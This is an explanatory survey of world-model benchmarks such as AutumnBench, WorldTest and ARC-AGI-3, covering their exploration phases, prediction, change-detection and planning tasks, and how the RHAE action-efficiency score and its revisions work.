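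The version of AutumnBench for people runs at three to eight frames per second and treats inaction as a no-op, so people see how the world behaves by itself whenever they stop to think. For models, the world stays still until the model chooses an action, so a model has to choose the no-op to wait. Any comparison of how often people and models wait partly reflects this difference.

### A hidden goal or none

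ARC Prize hides the goal to test whether agents can set goals for themselves. In vc33, for example, the player changes the volumes of objects until they reach certain heights. An agent could learn what every click does and still fail because it never realises that the heights matter.

The score therefore depends on both learning the rules and guessing the aim. An agent that wins 30% of its games may have lost the other 70% because it didn't understand the rules or because it didn't guess the aim. Winning the tutorial level usually makes the aim clear for the rest of the game, but an agent that never wins it still has to guess.

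An agent can also win without learning much. Suppose the aim of the switch game is to turn on the light. Pressing A, then B if the light is still off, works under all four rules and takes 1.25 presses on average. Under three of the rules, the first press wins, so the agent doesn't find out whether the rule is OR, XOR or A alone. If extra actions lower the score, it would lose points by testing further. ARC Prize's later levels reduce this problem because they combine mechanics from earlier ones, so an agent may need a mechanic it didn't learn before.

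The designer can state the goal, as *Witness* does, so that the agent doesn't have to guess it. But an agent that knows the goal may look only for what it needs. In the treasure hunt, it could click every cell and ignore the bar.

WorldTest sets no goal during exploration, so the agent has no reason to prefer facts that help with one particular task. This suits small worlds such as the treasure hunt, which has only 30 possible actions at each step, few enough for an agent to try them all. An ARC-AGI-3 game that accepts clicks can have more than 4,000 actions, and an agent with no goal would have little basis for choosing which to try first.

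### Ending exploration and announcing the test

An AutumnBench agent ends the interaction phase by choosing an action called "go-to-test", and it gets a score only if it then completes the test. The agent therefore has to judge whether it knows enough, which is a useful skill to test. However, an agent that could have learned the rules may score low because it stopped exploring too soon. A designer could check for this by making the agent explore for longer and seeing whether its score improves.

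ARC Prize stops a model's run when it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. If people typically need 20 actions, the model gets 100. ARC Prize set the limit because of the cost of full runs, and *ARC-AGI-3* argues that it hardly affects scores, since wins that slow earn very little. That is a good reason to use the limit for scoring, but the limit also hides late learning, because an agent that would have understood the level at action 101 gets the same result as one that never would have.

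The designer must also decide what to tell the agent about the test. In WorldTest, the agent learns the type of task before exploring, including the form of the observations, the available actions and the scoring method. In AutumnBench, it learns that it will have to fill in hidden parts of a frame, notice a change in the rules, or reach a target arrangement. It doesn't learn which cells will be hidden, when the change will happen or what the target is. This keeps an unfamiliar test format from surprising the agent without letting it rehearse the answer.

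The agent can tailor its exploration to the announced task. If it expects to be given a target to reach, it can study how to move things and ignore everything it can't control. In AutumnBench, the agent answers only one type of question after each exploration, so the results don't show that a single world model can answer all three types. A stricter test would not announce the task, or would include all three types of question after the same exploration.

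Small differences in wording may also affect how agents use resets. In the instructions for the change-detection task, Warrier and colleagues tell the agent that it can reset the environment at any time. They leave this sentence out of the instructions for the other two tasks, although the general list of actions includes the reset for all three. A fair comparison across tasks would need the same wording in each.

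ARC Prize tells models much less. Its prompt at the March 2026 launch began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and otherwise explained only how to reply. Models also receive a list of available actions. Nothing in the prompt indicates that actions are counted, so a model that takes it literally has no reason to limit them. ARC Prize gave its human testers the same prompt and list of actions, so the omission doesn't by itself favour humans or models.

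### How earlier benchmarks handled exploration

Alchemy is a 3D video game from DeepMind in which potions change the size, colour and shape of stones, and therefore their value. The player earns points by dropping stones into a cauldron. In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) used the game to test whether agents can learn how to learn. A hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does and what each stone is worth. The chemistry stays the same for an episode of ten one-minute trials, then the game draws a new one. Each trial starts with three new stones and twelve new potions. A potion disappears when the player uses it, so each experiment leaves one fewer potion for improving the stones.

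The designers know all 167,424 possible chemistries, so they could build an ideal observer, a program that keeps track of every chemistry consistent with its observations. It averaged 284 points per episode, only four fewer than a program that was given the chemistry in advance. Good exploration therefore reduces the score very little in this game. The better of the two trained agents got 156 points, ten more than a program that dipped stones into potions at random until they reached the top value.

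Wang and colleagues then worked out how much an ideal observer could have inferred from the trained agent's actions. The actions had revealed the chemistry quite effectively, but the agent didn't use this information, and it went through as many potions in the last trial as in the first. When the researchers gave it the true chemistry in a simplified version without 3D graphics, its score rose almost to the ideal observer's level. This suggests that the agent's main weakness was in drawing conclusions from the evidence it gathered.

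The score alone could not have shown this, because the random program got half the ideal observer's points without any model of the potions. Alchemy also shows little about how an agent copes with a completely new kind of world, because the agents trained on 4.44 million episodes of the 3D game, an average of about 27 for each possible chemistry.

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark (*URLB*; Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), by contrast, has a phase without external reward, in which agents control a simulated walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm for up to two million steps. The agents then get 100,000 steps of rewarded practice on a task such as running or reaching a target, and their score depends on how well they perform afterward. The researchers fixed the length of both phases and saved each agent after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million exploration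 steps, so they could measure how much extra exploration helped.

During the reward-free phase, the agents generated their own rewards. Some methods rewarded varied experiences, and others rewarded results the agent predicted badly. Rewarding prediction errors is risky in a random world, because an agent that seeks surprises could watch the treasure hunt's flickering bar forever. One of the eight methods instead rewarded actions whose results the agent was uncertain about, which is closer to rewarding information gain.

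The benchmark can show that an agent gained something useful from free exploration, but not that it learned a world model. The agent may have learned to balance and walk, which would help with running even if it could not predict anything. It also keeps learning during the 100,000 rewarded steps, so its final performance doesn't show what it knew when exploration ended. None of the eight original methods solved the benchmark, but *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported near-optimal performance a year later.

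Warrier and colleagues, who created AutumnBench, compare it with these benchmarks and several others on three criteria: whether exploration is reward-free, whether the test environment differs from the explored one, and whether agents can answer in any form. AutumnBench is the only interactive benchmark in the comparison that meets all three, but its creators also chose the criteria.

MiniHack (2021), a toolkit for building reinforcement-learning tasks from the dungeon game NetHack, meets only the last of these criteria. Its agents explore for a reward and are tested in the same environment. A high score shows that an agent can complete the task, but the agent could have memorised a routine.

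DiscoveryWorld (2024), a virtual environment for automated scientific discovery, meets the other two. Agents can investigate freely, then must report what they found in a set form. This can show that an agent has an explicit explanation, which neither a MiniHack reward nor an Alchemy score can. But a language model must grade the answers, and Warrier and colleagues' objection to set answer formats applies too.

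## Testing prediction, change detection and planning

When an agent stops exploring, the tester must find out what it has learned. Warrier and colleagues compare the agent to someone who often cooks in their own kitchen. That person can tell from the steam how long a covered pot still needs, plan the steps of several recipes, and notice when the knives have moved to another drawer. AutumnBench has a task for each of these abilities: masked-frame prediction, planning and change detection. Each of the 43 worlds has one problem of each type, for 129 in total.

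### The WorldTest protocol

WorldTest turns a question about a world into a second world in which the agent has something to do. It works in six steps:

1. The tester tells the agent which type of task it will face.
2. The agent explores the base environment $\mathcal{M}$ without reward.
3. The agent ends the interaction phase.
4. The tester samples parameters $\xi$ and uses them to build a challenge environment.
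5. The agent acts in the challenge environment.
6. The tester scores what the agent did there.

Each type of task is a function $\tau$ that produces everything the test phase needs:

$$\tau(\mathcal{M}, \xi) = (\mathcal{M}', J, H)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}'$ is the challenge environment, $J$ is the objective, and $H$ is the time horizon, the number of steps the agent may take. The agent knows $\tau$ but not $\xi$ while it explores.

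| Task | Parameters $\xi$ | Challenge environment $\mathcal{M}'$ | Objective $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked-frame prediction | A sequence of actions and the cells to hide | A recording that the agent steps through | Pick the option that fits the hidden cells |
| Change detection | The new rule and the condition that triggers it | A copy of the world whose rules change partway | Mark the first changed frame |
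| Planning | Part of the grid and its target colours | The base world without the reset | Produce the target colours |

The tester never inspects how the agent stores its knowledge, so anything that can receive frames and choose actions can take the test, including a person, a language model or a search program. A person sees a coloured grid and uses a keyboard and mouse. A language model receives the same grid as an array of colour names and replies with an action in text. For masked frames, a person drags a slider through the recording, while a model uses the commands `step` and `rewind`.

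The test has the same rules for people and models but may not be equally difficult for them. A model reads a 16×16 frame as a list of 256 colour names, where a shape that a person sees at a glance may be hard to spot. Scoring only behaviour also means a lucky guess counts as much as a correct inference.

### A ball and a button

A small constructed world shows how an agent can use one rule to answer all three types of question. It has two rows of seven cells. A blue ball starts in cell 4 of the top row, moves one cell to the right at each step, and leaves a yellow trail that never fades. Clicking a red button in the bottom row reverses the ball, which moves one cell in its new direction in the same step. If the ball reaches either end of the row, it stays there until a click turns it around. Its direction is a latent variable, because nothing on the grid shows it.

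Suppose an agent watches the ball roll right, resets the world, clicks the button once and watches the ball roll left. It might conclude that the button sends the ball left. The correct rule and this mistaken one agree about the first click but not about the second:

| Step | Action | Ball's cell if clicks reverse it | Ball's cell if clicks send it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Click | 3 | 3 |
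| 2 | Click | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | No-op | 5 | 1 |

### Masked-frame prediction

In this task, the agent steps through a recording of the world it explored. Towards the end, a mask covers part of the grid. The agent then chooses which of six options belongs in the masked part of the last frame, and scores 1 for the right choice and 0 for a wrong one. In worlds with random dynamics, the designers make sure that exactly one option is right however the random events turn out.

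Suppose the recording of the ball world uses the actions in the table, and the mask covers the top row from step 2 onwards. The agent sees the ball in cell 4, then in cell 3, and then only the actions. An agent that knows the rule picks the option with the ball in cell 5 and a yellow trail in cells 3 and 4. An agent that thinks the button sends the ball left picks the option with the ball in cell 1.

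If the mask appeared one step later, the agent would see the ball return to cell 4 after the second click. An agent that had misunderstood the button could then correct its mistake during the test.

Giving the agent options makes the answers easy to grade, but it also lets the agent succeed with partial knowledge. Suppose the six options put the ball in cells 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. An agent that knows nothing about the button, but has noticed that the ball moves one cell per step, can work out that a ball in cell 3 must be in cell 1, 3 or 5 two steps later. This raises its chance of guessing correctly from one in six to one in three.

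### Change detection

In change detection, the agent acts in a copy of the world that starts with the old rules. One rule changes when a hidden condition is met. When the agent believes it has seen the change, it presses a "found the change" button, looks back through the frames and marks the earliest one that shows the change.

The change time $t^*$ is the first step at which the agent's observations were impossible under the old rules. If $o'_{0:t}$ are the frames from the altered world and $a_{1:t}$ are the agent's actions, then

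$$t^* = \min \{\, t \ge 1 : P_{\mathcal{M}}(o'_{0:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = 0 \,\}$$

Suppose the ball world's button stops working at the third click. The agent clicks twice, waits one step and clicks again. The first three steps look normal and leave the ball in cell 5, moving right. At step 4, the old rules would send it back to cell 4, but it rolls on to cell 6. The change time is therefore 4, and an agent that knows the button's rule can see this immediately.

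The agent that predicts the button will send the ball left reports a change too early. At step 2 it expects the ball in cell 2 but sees it in cell 4, so it marks step 2 as the change, even though the mismatch comes from an error in its own world model.

The agent also has to trigger the change. If it only watches the ball, or clicks once or twice, the altered world behaves exactly like the original. Some of AutumnBench's changes are hard to trigger by accident, and in two worlds random play never did so within 1,000 steps.

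Defining the change time by what is impossible under the old rules gives every problem an exact answer, but it rules out some changes that people would notice. For example, if the random error in the treasure hunt became 1 at every step, the bar would stop flickering. A person would soon suspect that something had changed, but an unbroken run of 1s is unlikely, not impossible, under the old rules. This change would have no change time, so AutumnBench could not use it.

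The rule change must also be visible as soon as it takes effect. A change to a hidden timer would not qualify if it affected the grid only ten steps later.

### Scoring a marked change

If the agent marks frame $t$, its score is

$$
\text{score}(t) =
\begin{cases}
0 & \text{if } t < t^* - 1 \\
1 & \text{if } t = t^* - 1 \text{ or } t = t^* \\
\dfrac{1.377}{1 - r e^{-r}} - 1.178 & \text{if } t > t^*, \text{ where } r = t/t^*
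\end{cases}
$$

Full credit for marking one step early presumably allows for agents that mark the last normal frame instead of the first changed one. For later frames, the score depends on the ratio $r$. An agent that marks step 8 in the ball world has $r = 8/4 = 2$. Since $2e^{-2} \approx 0.271$, its score is

$$\frac{1.377}{1 - 0.271} - 1.178 \approx 0.71$$

The other possible answers in the ball world score as follows:

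| Marked step | Ratio $r$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or earlier | 0.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.75 or 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.20 |

The score never falls below 0.199 for a late answer, because $re^{-r}$ approaches zero and leaves $1.377 - 1.178$.

This formula strongly favours late answers over early ones. Suppose an agent thinks the change is equally likely to have happened at step 4 or step 8. If it marks step 4, it scores 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. If it marks step 8, it scores 1 or 0.71, for an average of about 0.86. An agent that understands the scoring will therefore mark a late frame whenever it is unsure.

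An agent can score without understanding the environment. Random play triggers AutumnBench's changes within 1,000 steps in 80% of cases on average. If the test lasts that long, an agent that acts at random throughout and marks the last frame earns at least $0.8 \times 0.199 \approx 0.16$ on average.

The ratio also makes the penalty for the same delay much smaller when the change comes later. Marking the change four steps late loses 0.29 points if it happened at step 4, but less than 0.001 if it happened at step 100. In the ball world the agent decides when to make the third click, so it can reduce the penalty for mistakes by waiting before that click.

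The score doesn't depend on how quickly the agent notices the change, although the instructions tell models to report it as soon as they detect it. An agent can continue for 50 more steps to make sure, then go back and mark the correct frame for full credit. The task measures how accurately the agent identifies when the change happened. To test alertness, a designer would have to score when the agent presses the button.

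### Planning

In the planning test, the agent returns to the base world and gets target colours for part of the grid. The tester checks the grid after every step. The agent scores 1 if that part ever matches the target, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the target for cells 2 to 6 of the ball world's top row is black, yellow, yellow, blue, black. The agent has to bring the ball to cell 5 and leave a trail in cells 3 and 4, without touching cell 2 or cell 6. It can do this by clicking twice and then waiting one step. This reverses the masked-frame problem, in which the agent was given the actions and had to find the picture.

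An agent that mistakenly thinks the button sends the ball left will find no plan, because the ball has to go left to mark cell 3 and, under that rule, could never come back.

Without a reset, a careless experiment can make the target unreachable. If the agent waits two steps to see what happens, the ball enters cell 6, which can never be black again. But the agent can still learn from harmless experiments. If it clicks twice, for example, it will see the ball turn back, discover its mistake and be one step away from the target. Reaching the target therefore doesn't prove that the agent knew the rule when it finished exploring.

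The ball world allows 14 clicks, four arrow keys and the no-op, so there are $19^3 = 6{,}859$ sequences of three actions. An agent that understands the world needs to consider only two choices at each step, to click the button or not, which leaves eight sequences. A 16×16 grid allows 261 actions and almost 18 million sequences of three, so knowing which actions have no effect helps even more.

However, an agent doesn't always need this knowledge. On average, random play reaches the goal of an AutumnBench planning problem within 1,000 steps in about 40% of attempts, so some successes are weak evidence about the agent's world model.

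### Using a next-frame predictor

Many world models in machine learning are next-frame predictors, which estimate the probability of each possible next frame from the frames and actions so far. Warrier and colleagues describe how such a predictor could attempt each task, and what an agent needs besides good predictions.

For a masked frame, the predictor simulates the recorded actions many times. It discards every simulation that conflicts with a visible cell, then picks the option that appears most often in the last frames of the remaining simulations. In a deterministic world such as the ball world, an accurate predictor needs only one simulation.

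Random worlds are harder. If the probe in the treasure hunt stays beside the nearest treasure, the bar has three equally likely readings at each step. The chance that a simulation matches ten visible readings in a row is $(1/3)^{10}$, or 1 in 59,049. Even 10,000 simulations would probably all fail, leaving the predictor with no matching simulations to count. It could avoid this by checking its simulations after every step and replacing any that fail with copies of those that still fit.

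For change detection, the predictor compares its surprise with the amount of surprise it expected. The surprise at a frame $x_t$ is $-\log \hat{p}(x_t)$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability it gave that frame in advance. The expected surprise is the entropy $\mathbb{H}[\hat{p}]$. The predictor reports the first step at which

$$-\log \hat{p}(x_t) > \kappa \, \mathbb{H}[\hat{p}]$$

where $\kappa$ is a threshold that the designer tunes on other data.

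In the treasure hunt example, the surprise and the entropy are both 1.58 bits at every step, so any $\kappa$ of at least 1 ignores the flickering. But if another world has a lamp that fails in 1% of steps, the entropy is 0.08 bits and a failure has a surprise of 6.6 bits, about 82 times as much. A $\kappa$ below about 82 would treat an ordinary failure as a rule change, and this false alarm earns nothing if the real change comes later.

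No single threshold works for both worlds, because raising $\kappa$ above 82 causes the opposite problem in the treasure hunt. The predictor there would ignore any surprise below 130 bits. A learned predictor might give an impossible reading a one-in-a-million chance, which is only 20 bits of surprise, so it would miss the change.

Researchers who build agents for changing environments have run into similar trouble. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, object that a designer who sets a threshold needs some idea of the changes to come. Their detector instead computes its own limit from four estimates of the current state. $B$ uses both the agent's history and the new image, $B_h$ uses only the history, $B_x$ uses only the image, and $B_0$ uses neither. With $D$ for the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability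 distribution is from another, the detector reports a change when this inequality fails:

$$D(B \,\|\, B_h) \le D(B \,\|\, B_0) - D(B \,\|\, B_x)$$

The left side measures how surprising the new image is to an agent that has the history. The right side measures how much information the image gives an agent that has nothing else to go on. In a familiar world, the history predicts the image well, so the left side is small. After a change, the left side rises sharply, and the right side may shrink because the model can no longer interpret the image.

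Zollicoffer and colleagues trained agents in normal environments and then placed them in altered ones, such as a grid world with new lava or the Atari game Freeway with invisible cars. They report that their change detector did better than existing methods, but it relies on a neural network that already models the normal world well. One rival method trained on a million transitions. AutumnBench's unlimited exploration would allow that many, but it would be far too many for a language model that has to choose every action.

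An agent that stores explicit rules can use a simpler test. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a test that reports a change when the same rule fails several times in a row, or when all the agent's predictions fail on consecutive visits to the same state. This suits AutumnBench because the agent can wait for repeated failures and then mark the first one without losing points. The designer has to choose how many failures are enough, and the test would miss a change that shows up only once.

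For planning, a tree search uses the predictor as a simulator. Starting from the current frame, it simulates sequences of actions, favoring those that look promising while still trying neglected ones. The agent takes the action that the search explored most, then keeps the relevant part of the tree. It searches again if the next frame is surprising or if the best actions look almost equally good.

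Small errors add up in such a search. If a predictor gets each frame right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts all 50 steps of a plan correctly only about 61% of the time. Replanning helps, but not if the agent has already made an irreversible mistake.

A model that predicts well may therefore plan badly, or the reverse. *AnyGoal* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating world models, lets researchers check this by running the same trained model on both prediction and planning. It also tests the model on goals that were not used in training.

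### What the three tasks leave untested

An agent can solve all three ball-world problems without knowing that the ball waits at the ends of the row, because none of them depends on that rule. A single problem of each type covers only some of a world's rules, so even a perfect score doesn't show that the agent has learned them all. WorldTest itself allows a more thorough test, because the tester can sample new values of $\xi$ and set several problems of the same type about one world.

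An agent that gives a wrong answer may know the rule but have lost track of the grid's state while applying it. *Grid-Bench* (2026) isolates this problem by giving language models the rules and asking for the grid that results from a list of events. The grids have 252 or 256 cells, and the lists have 0, 1, 8, 16, 32 or 64 events. With no events, the model only has to reproduce the starting grid, so this case tests whether it can handle the format.

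AutumnBench does not require the agent to state a rule. Warrier and colleagues point out that an agent might generate an accurate video of a cook at work but be unable to turn it into a recipe. Similarly, an agent that could not state the rules it had learned could still do well on AutumnBench. This limitation comes from letting agents store their knowledge in any form. It matters most if people want to use what the agent has found, for example in science, where a good prediction without an explanation is often not enough.

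Change detection also ends once the agent has marked a frame, so the agent never has to use the new rule. In the ball world, it could notice that the button has stopped working without realising that the ball will now roll to the end of the row and stay there. *MapShift*, a benchmark for agents in simulated spaces, tests what the agent can do after a change. The agent first explores without a task reward. The tester then makes a controlled change to the environment, and the agent has to plan, draw inferences and adapt in the changed version. The changes come in several degrees of severity and may affect distances, connections between places, dynamics or the meaning of things.

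Finally, AutumnBench doesn't test whether an agent can apply a learned rule in a new setting. Ying and colleagues distinguish two versions of this ability. A player who learns what a mushroom does on the first level of Super Mario can use that knowledge on the next level, and a player who has mastered one platform game can learn another more quickly. AutumnBench's planning problems take place in the world the agent has already explored, so they test neither. ARC-AGI-3 tests transfer between levels, because its later levels build on the rules of earlier ones.

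WorldTest could include such questions. For the ball world, $\tau$ could return a longer row with two balls and the same button. An agent that had only memorised the positions in the original row would fail, while one that had learned that clicks reverse the ball could reasonably guess what to try. But the designer would have to decide whether one button should reverse both balls. The original world doesn't determine this, so the agent couldn't have learned the answer by exploring it.

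## Scoring agents by the number of actions they need

Unlike AutumnBench, ARC-AGI-3 has no separate test phase, so its score has to come from the play itself. ARC Prize counts the actions an agent takes to finish each level and compares that count with the number people need. It calls the resulting score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE).

### Why count actions

*ARC-AGI-3* defines intelligence as efficiency in dealing with something new. Its designers chose the number of actions to stand for every resource an agent might use, including observations, time and computing power, and they call this choice opinionated.

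The count starts when the agent first encounters the environment, so it covers both exploration and execution. It excludes reasoning and tool calls. Testers can count people's actions the same way, but they have no obvious common unit for measuring a person's thinking and a model's.

### How RHAE works

For each level $l$ that the agent finishes, let $a_l$ be its number of actions and $h_l$ the human baseline. The level score is

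$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

An unfinished level scores 0. The baseline for each level is the upper median of the action counts of people who finished it on their first try. If four or five people did so, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

ARC Prize compares levels one at a time because their lengths differ so much. In vc33, people need about 50 actions for level 6 and fewer than five for level 1. If the score used the total for the whole game, five extra actions on level 6 would count the same as five extra on level 1, where they would more than double the level's length.

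The level scores then go into a weighted average in which each level's weight is its number. If the game has $n$ levels and the agent finishes the first $k$, its score for the game is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term is a cap that depends on how many levels the agent finished. Without it, an agent that finished four of five levels with the maximum score of 1.15 would get 76.7%. The cap limits that agent's score to 66.7%. The total score is the plain average over all games.

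The designers based RHAE on Success weighted by Path Length, a measure from robot navigation that compares a robot's route with the shortest one. RHAE compares agents with people instead, so an agent doesn't have to play perfectly to get 100%.

*ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the 1.15 limit. Its formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of $1.15^2 \approx 1.32$, but its text gives the maximum as 115%. In ARC Prize's current documentation, the ratio is squared and then limited to 1.15. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a system that plays the games from images, gives the official scorer's formula in the same order. The limit therefore applies after squaring, so an agent reaches it by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

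The order of squaring and applying the limit affects how much a good level can make up for a bad one. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 100 actions each, and the agent gets the maximum score on the first four. It can take up to 119 actions on the last level and still score 100%. If the limit came before squaring, it could take 167.

### Undo, reset and failed attempts

The scoring rules count every command that affects the game state, which includes undo and reset, although the rules don't name them. ARC Prize lists undo among the numbered game actions, and *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) states that a reset counts too.

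A wrong move followed by an undo therefore counts as two actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the count for a level is cumulative, so it also includes failed attempts. If an agent loses after 15 actions, resets, and then wins in 10, it has used 26 actions, including the reset. With a baseline of 10, it scores 15% on that level, even though its winning attempt was as short as a typical person's whole play.

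### A worked example

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An agent finishes the first four in 10, 12, 20 and 40 actions and never finishes the fifth.

| Level | Agent's actions | Ratio $h/a$ | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.833 | 0.694 | 2 | 1.389 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
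| 5 | Unfinished | – | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 3.389 |

The agent has completed 10/15 of the game by weight, or 66.7%, but it scores only $3.389 / 15 \approx 22.6\%$. With the plain ratio instead of its square, it would score

$$\frac{1 + 2(0.833) + 3(0.5) + 4(0.25)}{15} \approx 34.4\%$$

Squaring the ratio lowers the agent's score by nearly 12 points, 10 of them from levels 3 and 4, where it was slowest. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half credit too generous for an agent that needs twice as many actions as a person. This is a judgement about emphasis, since the plain ratio also measures efficiency.

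Squaring also means that an agent gains little by finishing a level inefficiently. The agent would gain 2.1 points by finishing level 5 in 40 actions, but 5 points if it instead cut level 4 from 40 actions to 20.

Very different agents can get similar scores. An agent that matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2 and then gets stuck scores 20%, while one that finishes all five levels in 22 actions each scores 20.7%. The number of levels completed helps tell such agents apart. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) gives both figures for an agent from the company Symbolica, which finished 113 of 182 public levels (62%) with an RHAE of 36.08%.

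### What the cut-off costs

The formula shows why ARC Prize expects its cut-off at five times the human median to have little effect. A win after that point would earn less than $(1/5)^2 = 4\%$ of the credit for the level. Even if an agent were that slow on every level, it would lose less than 4 points in total. (*ARC-AGI-3* illustrates its scoring with an agent that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10, but the cut-off would stop that agent at 50.)

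This reasoning assumes that a slow agent stays slow. The levels come in order, so an agent stopped on one level never reaches the later ones. Suppose the agent in the five-level game needs 60 actions to understand level 1, then finishes each of the others in 10. It would score 93.5% without the cut-off but scores 0 with it.

That case is extreme because first levels are meant to be easy, but some evidence suggests that the limit matters. *VISTA* reports that many runs reached the official limits with games unfinished. Its developers raised the limits from five times the baseline per level to 2,000 actions per game, and from 12 hours to 48. The score on the 25 public games rose from 47.32 to 51.66. Extra wins that took more than five times the baseline number of actions could have added less than 4 points, so they can't explain the whole gain of 4.34. The agent may have gone on to play later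 levels more efficiently, but the longer time limit or chance could also explain the difference.

### How the rules changed

ARC Prize has revised the formula twice. It added the squaring and the level weights on 9 March, in the same month as the launch, according to its toolkit changelog (ARC Prize, 2026). With a plain average of unsquared ratios, the agent in the worked example would score 51.7%.

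The second revision came on 14 April, three weeks after the launch. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. At that time, no level could score more than 100%. The revision changed the baseline to the median player and raised the limit to 115%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). The cap by completed levels was introduced the same day. The 20 April version of the technical report uses the new rules.

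Squaring makes the score more sensitive to the choice of baseline. If the second-best player in the worked example had needed 8 actions per level instead of 10, the agent's score would have been 14.5% instead of 22.6%.

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the April changes. First, under the old scoring, a person could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%, because better results on the other levels couldn't make up for the weak one. Second, a single lucky player could set a baseline that others would rarely match through skill alone.

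The earlier example of a door that opens when the player clicks one of 64 identical cells shows how large the second problem could be. If ten people click cells in random order without repeating any, the second-best will need about 12 clicks and the upper-median player about 35. A new player who searches the same way would average about 33% under the launch rules and about 87% under the April rules. The April average is still below 100% because good luck can raise a score by at most 15%, while bad luck can lower it by far more.

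### Why the launch scores differ

The two versions of the technical report also give different scores for the models at launch. *Workspace Optimization* repeats the earlier figures:

| Model | Earlier figure | Version of 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0% | 0.10% |

The new rules explain only part of this. They can't lower the score for a given run, because the median player never needs fewer actions than the second-best and the higher limit can only add credit. GPT-5.4's fall from 0.26% to 0.20% must therefore have another cause, such as new runs, different settings or revised games. ARC Prize updated 15 of the 25 public games on the day it changed the rules, and it may also have changed some of the semi-private games, which these scores are based on. It estimated that the new rules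 added about half a point for both people and AI, but none of these four models gained that much.

The differences are tiny in any case. In a six-level game, finishing level 1, the tutorial, at the human baseline earns 1/21 of the game's score. Over the 55 semi-private games, that adds 0.09 points to the total. A score of 0.50% thus equals about six tutorial levels finished at human pace, and GPT-5.4's two scores differ by less than one such level adds. Neither table can reliably rank the models, but both show that all four were very far from the human baseline. Anyone quoting a launch score should say which version it comes from.

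### Objections to the action count

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the benchmark is meant to test: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. RHAE combines them into one number. Suppose two agents each take 30 actions on a level with a baseline of 10, so both score 11%. One may have understood the level after 5 actions and then carried out its plan badly, while the other may have explored for 20 actions and then won in 10. ARC Prize points out that separate level scores show where an agent is weak, but they identify only the level. A researcher has to look at the replay to find out which ability was weak.

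The count also isn't a pure measure of learning, though *ARC Prize 2025* equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. Even an agent that already knows the rules needs some actions to win. The same weakness in exploration can therefore cost much more on a level with a short solution:

| | Short solution | Long solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest actions that can win | 2 | 8 |
| Human baseline | 10 (8 extra) | 10 (2 extra) |
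| Agent's actions | 18 (16 extra) | 12 (4 extra) |
| Level score | 31% | 69% |

In both cases the agent used twice as many extra actions as the person. A tester who knew the shortest solution could subtract its length from both counts before comparing them. *Witness*, which also uses RHAE, stores the shortest solution to each level and reports a version of the score that uses it as the reference. That version measures how close an agent comes to perfect play. This is a harder standard, because even an excellent learner has to use some actions to find the rules.

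Another objection is that RHAE ignores computing power, so two agents with the same score may have used very different amounts of it. This is partly intentional, since an agent with a good world model can try plans in a simulation instead of in the real environment. ARC Prize responds by plotting each official score against the cost of the run. The plot shows which searches were expensive, but cost is a rough measure of computing because prices change and differ between companies.

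Agents may also receive different instructions about how many actions to use. The official prompt at the launch included only the instruction to win, while the prompt in *VISTA* includes an instruction to use "as few game actions as possible". A difference between scores obtained with these two prompts may partly reflect the instructions.

A lucky guess can also earn the same score as an insight, so the action count alone can't always show which one occurred on a given level. ARC Prize's checks against random play, the small weight of the tutorial level and the reuse of rules in later levels limit this problem, and averaging over many games reduces the effect of luck further.

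RHAE separates weak agents poorly. On a level with a baseline of 10 actions, improving from 50 actions to 40 adds only about 2 percentage points to the level score, while improving from 20 to 10 adds 75. A forum user called momom2 objects that the baseline is noisy, that squaring penalizes below-human play for no good reason, and that the limit hides above-human play. The user thinks RHAE comes close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches the best human. That overstates the problem, because the baseline is now the median player and an agent that needs 50% more actions than the baseline still gets 44% of the credit.

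The complaint about above-human play is right, because an agent that finishes every level in 90% of the baseline number of actions scores 100%, and so does one that needs only half. As more agents approach 100%, RHAE will become less useful for comparing their efficiency. *VISTA* therefore also reports the total number of actions, and *Witness* reports RHAE without the limits.

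## Setting human baselines and reference agents

RHAE compares agents with people, so its scores depend on which people ARC Prize tested and how it summarised their results. AutumnBench scores each problem without reference to people, but Warrier and colleagues use a human score to show how far models fall short of people. They also tested two reference agents, one that acts at random and one that has the true rules.

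### The two human studies

| | AutumnBench | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 517, online | 486, in person in San Francisco |
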